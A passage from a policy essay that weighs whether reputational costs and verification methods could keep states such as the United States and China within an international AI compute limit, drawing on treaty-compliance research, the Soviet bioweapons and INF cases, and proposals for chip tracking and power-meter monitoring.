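Governments may also disagree about whether a violation has happened. In 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his assistant Richard Perle claimed that Soviet violations of arms control treaties threatened vital interests, justified unilateral measures and made negotiation pointless. The secretary of state and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Soviets were largely complying, and Reagan said he would continue to observe the treaties. Two years later he signed another with Moscow. The alleged violations divided even a single government, but this episode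 does not show how states respond to clear violations, which are the subject of Blandford's theory.

#### When nobody can resist

American interventions in Latin America show a more important limit on the argument. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had illegally used force by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. According to Blandford, the United States was the greatest outside threat to Latin American countries during the Cold War. Yet most of them sided with it instead of allying against it, because they were weak and far from any power that could have protected them.

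If a country gained a decisive lead in AI, other governments would have every reason to fear it, but they might decide that resistance was hopeless and try to stay on good terms. The security risk of a violation therefore has its own last-round problem, since it deters a government least when cheating would leave that government no longer vulnerable to the others.

It is also hard to decide how much of the rival's response to count as a reputational cost. Blandford treats rearmament after a violation as partly reputational, since the other side is reacting to what it has learned about the violator's intentions. Under a compute limit, rearming would largely mean resuming the race. If all of that counted as reputation, reputation would deter a breakout in Gan's example, because the violator would lose exactly the 2.2 required from a resumed race. But most of that response is better described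 as reciprocity. Even if the rival learned nothing about the violator's character, it would have a good reason to resume the race, since it could no longer rely on the limit for protection.

The loss of alliances and of help from third countries is more plausibly reputational, and it could add to the deterrent effect of a resumed race. If this loss is worth 0.5, a violator would lose 2.7 in total if caught, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 26%. On these figures, the added loss would help deter violations but could not replace the rival's response.

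### How decisive would the lead be?

Much of the temptation to defect comes from the assumption in Gan's table that a breakout brings complete control if the rival does not answer in time. If the violator ended up with only a fraction s of the control, the breakout would be worth 3.2 × s, and it would be worth more than cooperation only if s were above 78%. A lead that raised a country's share from half to three quarters would therefore not be worth the risk and expense, even with no penalty.

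A government would also be unsure beforehand how much it would gain. Suppose a breakout either brings full control or fails and leaves control evenly divided. With the other figures unchanged, it is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 56%. Now add the last-round problem by assuming that a lost reputation matters only after a failure, since a successful violator no longer needs anyone's trust. With a 32% chance of discovery, the loss that would deter the attempt is about

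- 0.5 if the chance of success is 60%,
- 2.3 if it is 70%,
- 5.9 if it is 80%, and
- 17 if it is 90%.

The reputational loss needed to deter a breakout rises so quickly because a higher chance of success makes the breakout more valuable and makes the government less likely to suffer that loss. If success is certain, no loss is large enough to deter the breakout. Reputation could plausibly deter a risky attempt, but a government confident of success would have little reason to consider its reputation.

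Gan's own simulations give some reason to doubt that a secret project would be decisive, at least for the country that is behind. In them, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the follower cheats from the beginning of a three-year pause and the leader does nothing, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position. But the follower then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

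If the first country to reach that level wins, the follower would therefore gain little from its violation. Gan's payoffs apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government can use it, perhaps for cyberattacks, before either side reaches that level. The result also depends on assumptions about diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. A follower with research capacity closer to the leader's would be harder to overtake again.

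The leader, by contrast, would start a secret advance from the most capable models and would not need to learn from anyone. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower has a year to respond and does not derive that figure from the model. So if the leader expects the larger share of control under an agreement, it has less motive than the follower to break out, but its breakout is more likely to be decisive. A test of whether reputation is enough would have to consider each government separately.

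### When a government fears its own breakout

Many people who want a compute limit think that the danger from advanced AI is much greater than 20%. If the governments thought so too, they would need less deterring. With the other values fixed, a lone breakout is worth

5 × (1 − p₁) − 0.8

to the government that attempts it. This falls below the 2.5 from cooperation when p₁ exceeds 34%. A government that believed its secret project had more than about a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe would prefer to keep the agreement, with no inspections and no reputation at stake.

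It still might not pause. Suppose it puts the risk at 40%, whether one country advances or both do. If its rival pauses, it receives 2.5 by pausing too and 2.2 by breaking out alone, so it prefers to pause. If its rival advances, it receives 0.4 by waiting and 1.0 by joining the race, so it prefers to race. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which either side may race because it fears that the other will, even though both would rather pause together.

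On these figures, a government should pause only if it is at least two thirds sure that its rival will too. If it puts the risk at 50%, it needs to be only one third sure. If it puts the risk above 70%, it should pause whatever its rival does, because survival would be so unlikely that its expected share of control would be worth less than the extra cost of development.

Reputation can more easily sustain a limit in an assurance problem, where neither government gains by cheating if the other complies. A record of kept promises only has to make the rival more confident that the government will comply, and inspections would help in the same way. A poor record would do harm even if both governments wanted the limit to hold.

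The table below gives the reputational loss needed to deter a breakout for different beliefs about the risk and values of control. It again assumes a 32% chance of discovery, no other response, and a breakout that brings full control. A zero means the government would not want to break out even without a reputational loss.

| Value of control (Z) | Risk 15% | Risk 20% | Risk 30% | Risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
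| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Modest changes in beliefs about AI raise the reputational loss needed to deter defection from zero to several times the value of the agreement. Much of the disagreement about whether states would keep a compute limit is therefore likely to be about AI. People who expect superintelligence to be controllable and decisive will think reputation is far too weak to deter defection, while those who expect it to be uncontrollable will see little temptation to defect.

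Gan considers two figures for the chance that unrestrained development ends in catastrophe, 75% from the AI Futures Project and a lower case of 25%. Both cover a whole period of development rather than one secret advance, so they are only roughly comparable with p₁. But they fall on opposite sides of the 34% threshold, which suggests that the present range of estimates can do little to settle whether p₁ is above it.

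Governments may disagree about the danger, and deterrence is probably weakest when one thinks advancing is fairly safe and the other thinks a race would be very dangerous. Gan finds that if a race at the start of the pause carried an 80% risk, a leader that discovered a secret advance would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to respond would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. A rival that put the risk of advancing alone at 20% could therefore expect no response if it cheated during those months. Damage to its reputation would then be almost the only penalty it faced, and would have to supply the full 2.2.

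Neither government has made its estimate of the risk public. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. A government might say this because it considers the danger fairly small, because it considers the danger large but the value of control larger still, or because it does not trust China to pause. Public statements of fear would not reliably show how large a government thinks the risk is, since a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to exaggerate. To convince the other side that its fear was real, it would have to accept restraints that only a government afraid of the technology would find worthwhile, such as inspections of its own most advanced laboratories.

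## What does the record show about the reputational price of breaking agreements?

In Gan's example, reputation alone could deter a breakout only if the violator stood to lose more than the agreement was worth. No state has yet been bound by an international compute limit, but researchers have studied what happened to governments that broke or left other agreements. Most of the systematic evidence concerns money and trade, while the evidence on weapons is mostly single cases.

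### Debt and foreign exchange

The clearest evidence that governments benefit from a record of keeping agreements comes from sovereign lending. *Reputation and International Cooperation* (Tomz 2007) covers three centuries of it and finds that investors charged unfamiliar borrowers more than those that had paid reliably for years. A government in default usually had to settle with its old creditors before it could borrow again. Tomz found little sign that creditors' governments had forced debtors to pay by sending warships or cutting off trade, so retaliation does not explain repayment well. Downs and Jones mention a similar case from the 1840s, when American states repaid foreign creditors who could no longer sue them in federal courts. The economist William English attributes this largely to the states' concern for their reputations.

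But lenders are unusually well placed to punish a broken promise. They know at once when a government misses a payment, and they can charge it a higher interest rate without losing anything. The government also gains no more by defaulting than the amount it owes. Little of this would be true of a compute limit. Tomz's results are good evidence that concern for reputation can lead governments to keep their promises, but those results may not apply to a contest for military advantage.

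Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied a promise that resembles an arms agreement in that hardly anyone formally punishes a state for breaking it. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty may not restrict payments for current transactions such as imports and interest, so they must let local firms buy the foreign currency needed for these payments. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions but very rarely penalizes violations, so Simmons expected investors and traders to enforce the promise by taking their business elsewhere.

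Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement commit not to restrict payments for current international transactions without the IMF's approval. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, uses data on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%. Countries that had not accepted it did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. Much of this gap reflects differences in economic conditions. After allowing for those, Simmons estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

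Among the countries that had accepted the rule, those with a strong domestic rule of law complied much more often. Moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point rule-of-law scale lowered the chance of a violation by 45 percentage points, which Simmons attributes partly to the valuable reputations that such countries have to protect. Democracy made no difference. Countries that borrowed from the IMF broke the rule more often than others, so IMF loans probably don't explain why governments complied.

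Countries were also far more likely to break the rule when their neighbours did. Simmons suggests that investors learn little from a violation when many countries commit one at once, and that punishing them all would be expensive. A compute limit could break down similarly, because once one major power had exceeded the ceiling, the next would lose less reputation by exceeding it too.

### Would they have complied anyway?

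Simmons acknowledged that her estimate did not model why countries accept Article VIII. Von Stein took up this problem, which she compares to testing a drug on people who chose whether to take it. If those who took the drug already differed from those who did not, a later difference in their health is weak evidence of the drug's effect.

The signatories in Simmons's data differed from other countries before they signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and they already behaved much as signatories did. This is partly because IMF staff usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions and urged it to sign only once it had largely done so.

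Simmons controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore adds an unmeasured term to each of two equations, one for whether a country signs and one for whether it then restricts payments. If the two terms are unrelated, the ordinary comparison of signatories with non-signatories is sound. But if the unmeasured factors that make countries more likely to sign also make them less likely to restrict payments, that comparison overstates the treaty's effect.

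She estimated a correlation of −0.53 between the two terms for signatories. After correcting for it, she found that the legal promise made a country 13 points less likely to restore restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect after that. She concludes that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that do not intend to comply, because becoming a signatory takes enough political effort to deter them.

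Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign in good faith and later face a temptation it did not foresee. It will resist that temptation harder because it has staked its reputation. They add that good behaviour before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments want to be sure they can comply before they promise to.

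They also think von Stein blamed selection for differences that had other causes. When they reran her model, the first-year effect was 9.8 points, and it rose to 13.7 when they removed only the correction for selection. Selection therefore accounted for about 4 points, and most of the remaining gap between her result and Simmons's came from other choices, such as how to model the passage of time.

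Their preferred method pairs new signatories with countries that had similar histories but did not sign. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of 66 new signatories, and used openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade regime and democracy as signs of political will. They estimated that signing made restrictions 24 percentage points less likely in the following year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. That interval is wide, and pairing can remove only measured differences between countries.

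The promise seems to have had some effect, at least for a year or so, though nobody knows its size very precisely. This doesn't show that reputation produced the effect. Downs and Jones complain that when researchers find cooperation without a central enforcer, they regularly credit reputation, though fear of a direct response by the injured party might explain it as well.

Even the larger estimate would be discouraging for a compute limit. Suppose a state had a 40% chance of breaking the limit in any year, and promising to comply lowered this to 16%. Its chance of complying for five straight years would rise from 8% to 42%. The IMF's rules remained in place despite hundreds of violations, but a single violation might end a compute limit.

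Selection would also make it hard to learn from the first years of a compute limit. If 90 of 100 signatories had no developer capable of reaching the ceiling, only the other ten would give anything up by complying. Four of those ten could violate the limit, and it would still look successful because 96% of signatories had complied.

Screening can be useful in its own right. A compute limit could require each state to move its AI chips into monitored data centres before the treaty took effect. A government planning to cheat would find that harder to accept than simply signing. But screening would not help if it kept out the United States or China.

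### What states lose by leaving

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured how much cooperation a state loses after it withdraws from a treaty. The results show how governments treat a partner that has gone back on a commitment, but they don't measure the loss from a breach, because withdrawal is usually lawful.

The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt concentrates on the 222 occasions when a state was the first to leave a treaty and left alone. Schmidt counts how many of the departing state's existing treaties each remaining member ratified per year, and compares this with the count for similar states outside the abandoned treaty. The two groups' counts had moved in parallel before the withdrawal, so a gap that opened only afterwards was probably a result of it.

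After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the following seven years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this meant about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. States outside the treaty did not noticeably change their behaviour, although they also knew about the withdrawal.

Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to what they have experienced themselves. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the Iranian president said it had destroyed mutual trust. The Australian prime minister, whose country was not a party, expressed regret and pointed out that Trump had long promised to leave.

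Outsiders' weak response to treaty withdrawals is a problem for Guzman's theory, in which a state that breaks its word suffers in its dealings with every other state. If outsiders respond as weakly to a breach, a compute limit between only the United States and China would put little at risk beyond their relations with each other. A treaty with nearly universal membership, like the one MIRI proposes, would put more at risk because nearly every government would be an injured party. That is a better reason for small countries to join than any effect the treaty would have on their own training runs.

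The effect is also small. In the earlier worked example, a state that lost all cooperation for ever lost 9, where 1 is the value of a year's cooperation. If it instead lost 7.9% of that cooperation for seven years, its loss in today's terms would be

0.079 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) ≈ 0.37

This conversion is rough because it treats every treaty as equally valuable and a missing ratification as a fair measure of lost cooperation. But the result is well below the loss of 1 assumed for a lawful exit in the earlier comparison between cheating and leaving.

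A proven breach could damage a state's reputation much more than a withdrawal that follows the rules. The United Nations register that Schmidt used records almost only withdrawals of that kind, and omits states that stopped complying without withdrawing. It also includes withdrawals from treaties that nobody cared about, and the effect was larger when a withdrawal attracted more public attention. Withdrawals from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, though only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties. To supplement these, Schmidt examined France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's status of forces agreement. The other members had known of France's intentions but still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

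The evidence on states that break treaties while remaining in them is less systematic. Brewster notes that even the worst violators of human rights keep receiving invitations to join new treaties on the subject. Downs and Jones observe that states comply less often than one would expect if every breach affected every later agreement. Both observations are consistent with states suffering real but fairly small reputational harm when they break agreements.

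### What voters think

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher randomly chooses who hears about a breach. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure instead of penalties. Criticism from foreign countries increased respondents' support for complying. This suggests one way a bad reputation abroad could hurt a government at home, but the experiments measured Americans' stated views on their own country's policy, not how much less a foreign government would offer the United States in its next negotiation.

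Outside experiments, voters hear about treaties mostly from politicians they already like or dislike. Polls quoted in *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* found that 67% of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80% of Democrats opposed it. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, argues that a withdrawal announcement works mainly as a cue for the leader's own supporters, and that support for international cooperation stays largely intact abroad. The continued support abroad is reassuring for the agreements, but the supporters' response means that a president can leave one without much fear of losing the voters he depends on.

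### Reputation for resolve

Mercer and Press, two well-known sceptics of reputation, studied reputation for resolve rather than for keeping agreements. They asked whether a state that backs down in a crisis gets a reputation for weakness, so that others doubt its threats the next time. A state can have a strong reputation for resolve and a poor one for keeping agreements.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer found that in crises before the First World War, European powers seldom took a rival's retreat as a sign of inherent weakness and more often attributed it to circumstances. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press studied the crises of the 1930s and the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that leaders judged a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time, and gave little weight to whether the country had carried out earlier threats. In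 a statistical analysis, "Revisiting Reputation" (2015), however, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

None of this refutes the evidence on debt or treaties. Press's argument would matter for a compute limit only if governments judged promises the way they judge threats when their security was at stake. The United States would then estimate China's compliance from the chips China had and what it could gain by cheating, and would hardly consider its record of keeping agreements. A violator would lose little trust, because nobody would have relied on its reputation. Two security treaties give some evidence of whether governments behave this way.

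### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is about as close as any arms agreement has come to relying on reputation. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification, and to destroy any such stocks they already had. The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

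The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

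In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1981 the United States separately accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia. This weakened the American case, because several scientists concluded that the "yellow rain" cited as evidence was bee droppings. In 1984 the Reagan administration formally told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not prove this to governments that doubted it.

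Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2009) recounts that the American and British governments then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in private because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other negotiations. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and met with evasions. That July, the United States signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with the same government.

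In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and the main Russian military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Western governments meanwhile paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere.

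It is hard to find any loss the Soviet Union suffered because of this programme alone. Suspicion of Soviet cheating probably strengthened Western demands for inspections in other treaties, but Western governments would have wanted to inspect missiles anyway. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the proof was public. Even a large penalty would have been too distant to count for much, because more than fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force in 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 9 that begins fourteen years later is worth only about 2 at the start.

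The Soviet government went to great trouble to hide its biological weapons programme, which suggests that it expected discovery to do it harm. Concern for its reputation, or fear of how the West would respond, seems to have influenced how it cheated but not persuaded it to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. If his superiors believed this too, they may have thought they were matching an American violation.

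The Soviet case shows that a reputational penalty can fail to deter a state with a great deal of international cooperation to lose, even when almost nobody disputes what the treaty prohibits. It does not show that reputation never deters such programmes. Historians can study a secret programme after it comes to light, but a government that considered one and decided against it may leave no trace. Nor is every compliant member evidence that the convention worked. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, and most other members had never wanted such weapons.

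### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, was much easier to police. Both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and promised not to produce or flight-test new ones. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors from each country visited the other's sites until the inspection period ended in 2001.

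Russia had grown dissatisfied with the INF Treaty by the mid-2000s, because China and other nearby countries were free to build the missiles it had given up. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, writes in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that his Russian counterpart told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave. Russia could have left lawfully on six months' notice. Instead, it had begun to develop a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in secret, according to a November 2018 statement by Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence.

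Coats explained how Russia had used an exception in the treaty to disguise its violation. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. A developer might evade a compute limit in a similar way, by dividing a forbidden training run into parts that each seemed to comply.

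The United States raised the suspected violation privately with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia denied having any such missile. American officials said that Russia had begun deploying it by early 2017. The United States then named the missile, placed export restrictions on two Russian companies involved and started research on a missile of its own. Russia then admitted that the 9M729 existed but insisted that its range was under 500 kilometres, and made counter-accusations about American missile defence launchers in Romania.

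NATO's members jointly declared in December 2018 that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, more than five years after the United States first raised the matter. American officials had been reluctant to reveal their intelligence, and some allies were slow to accept the charge without it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

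Russia lost the INF Treaty's protection against new American missiles, and the United States tested one within weeks. But this was reciprocity, and the reputational loss is much harder to isolate. When the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, Western governments already distrusted Russia and had sanctioned it for annexing Crimea a few months earlier. The violation did not stop the United States from extending New START in 2021. American officials could value New START without trusting Russia, because it limited weapons that threatened the United States and had its own inspections.

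Russia may even have protected its reputation by cheating instead of leaving. A lawful withdrawal in 2007 would have made Russia responsible for ending a popular treaty and freed the United States immediately. By violating the treaty in secret, Russia kept the United States bound for more than a decade and left it to announce the treaty's end. Many people then blamed the United States. In the polls cited above, 74% of Democrats opposed the American withdrawal, while 73% of Republicans supported it. If a state expects that leaving will damage its reputation and that cheating only might, concern for its reputation can make cheating more attractive.

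Russia deployed the missile even though it had known since 2013 at the latest that the United States, its treaty partner, had discovered it. The remaining threat to its reputation was not enough to stop it. This is stronger evidence against relying on reputation than the Soviet case, because the Soviet government could still hope that nobody would ever be sure of its violation.

American officials say the 9M729 programme began several years after the last INF inspections. Russia's view of its security had changed by then, so the end of inspections may not have caused the violation. But while the inspections lasted, the United States made no comparable accusation of a secret new missile under the treaty.

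## Could a violation be detected in time to matter?

The United States first raised Russia's banned missile in 2013, but NATO's members did not jointly call it a violation until the end of 2018. A state with 100,000 H100s could reach a hundred times MIRI's ceiling in twelve days. If other governments took five years to agree that it had, their distrust would come too late to protect anyone, and a government tempted to cheat would know this.

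A rival can act on its own intelligence without convincing anyone else, but it has to learn of a violation early enough to respond. Evidence that persuades other governments can damage the violator's reputation even if it arrives later, as long as the violator still needs to be trusted.

Inspectors would often have longer than twelve days, because one forbidden run would rarely decide a competition between states. In Gan's example, a follower that begins six months behind needs a year of secret work to catch up with a leader that has paused. Someone would have to notice the work during that year.

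### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state says it does with its declared AI chips and checking that it has no undeclared ones. It describes six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

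Inspections of declared data centres could begin almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to ensure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the report compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty. The visits would show where the declared chips are, but not what they are computing, and inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about.

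Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow most new ones from the factory to a registered data centre. Inspectors might also check a chip's location by having it exchange signals with servers in known places, since the delay in its replies limits how far away it can be. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent that. Tracking also does little about chips bought before it started.

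Inspectors could use compute accounting to find out what known chips are doing. The data centre would log its work, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The lower the ceiling on training compute, the more complete the accounts must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or just under 4% of the total, so an audit that explained 96% of the month would still leave room for it. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole data centre for nearly four months, so a much less complete audit could rule it out. The rival governments would also have to build computers that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

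Power meters would let inspectors monitor a data centre without trusting its operator. When many chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a site whose operator claimed to be only running finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises tested, the most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the program still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model under this disguise took 93% to 267% more compute.

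These results are better than expected by Scher and Thiergart, who thought power readings would be hard to interpret if a state tried to mislead inspectors. But all the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. In the day-long test, Kimpson and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, so inspectors who metered 1,000 data centres would wrongly suspect about one honest operator a day. They would need further evidence before accusing a government.

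*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, but they would need other tools to tell whether that use complied with the agreement.

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can reveal undeclared sites, which meters at declared sites can't detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, international search warrants, and rewards like those of an American securities programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

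Baker and colleagues point out that the success of such methods depends on how many people take part in a secret project and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent because it had a huge staff, yet Western governments waited years for a well-placed defector. A secret AI project could be much smaller, but Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies would know roughly whom to watch.

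| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | How many chips are at declared sites | Secret sites, and what the chips compute | Almost at once |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Chips bought before tracking began | Physical checks soon; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Audits, meters and network taps | Whether known chips are training a large model | Anything at an unknown site | Mostly needs years of development |
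| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Small projects with loyal staff | Now, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Experts disagree about how soon the hardware could be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a range of estimates, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it can't be done. The Board thinks inspectors could verify some facts now or soon, such as how much compute a developer has and how much of it goes to training. Between rivals, though, even these checks would require equipment that neither side could secretly tamper with.

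### When falling compute needs defeat a policy

A method that works under one compute ceiling may fail under a lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors must control every collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. That means keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which the policy stops being effective.

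The controls on monitored chips and new chips should still work fairly well as the threshold falls. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. If inspectors can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. But the search for hidden chips has no comparable last resort, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller.

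Analysts can reliably find data centres in satellite images down to about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size have large, distinctive cooling equipment, while a site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively concealed it.

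By this standard, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is very low, because a site with 10,000 H100s could reach it in 28 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same site more than three years to reach. A higher ceiling is therefore much easier to police, but it permits the more powerful models that the low one is meant to prevent.

Better algorithms make detection fail sooner because they reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 in a little over two years. A ban on algorithmic research could slow this, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Scher cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading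 models, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Ownership records help, but they leave many chips untraced. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That is about 5% of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A's planners expect to remain untraced.

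If every new chip went to a monitored site, a state could not add to its secret stock after the agreement began, so inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen once someone finds a violation.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

A state suspected of cheating could open its bases and factories until its rival was satisfied, so fear of cheating doesn't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base may also discover how best to attack it.

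In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. If the watched state is to comply, cheating must put more at risk than it promises to gain. In simplified notation, this requires

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × A − k

As before, δ is the weight the state gives to the next period. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in any one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the agreement that the other state can withdraw, A is the advantage the new weapon would bring, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

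Suppose, with invented figures, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 2 and k is 0.2. The chance of detection in each period must then be at least 11% if the weapon is worth 4, and at least 61% if it is worth 8. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than half of all attempts would reveal so much that the watching state would prefer to attack or start an arms race. The two states could then agree to ban the weapon worth 4 but not the one worth 8.

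Without this conflict between transparency and security, Coe and Vaynman find that some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon. They also find that states need no inspectors if they can learn enough by their own means. Between the world wars, spies could follow the construction of battleships, so the great powers managed to limit those. They failed to limit armies and air forces. France wanted inspections to be sure of Germany's compliance, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose its own military weaknesses. (Spying had its limits even at sea, since the members of the 1936 naval treaty badly underestimated the *Yamato*.)

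Iraq shows how much damage the conflict can do. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the American government, which invaded in 2003.

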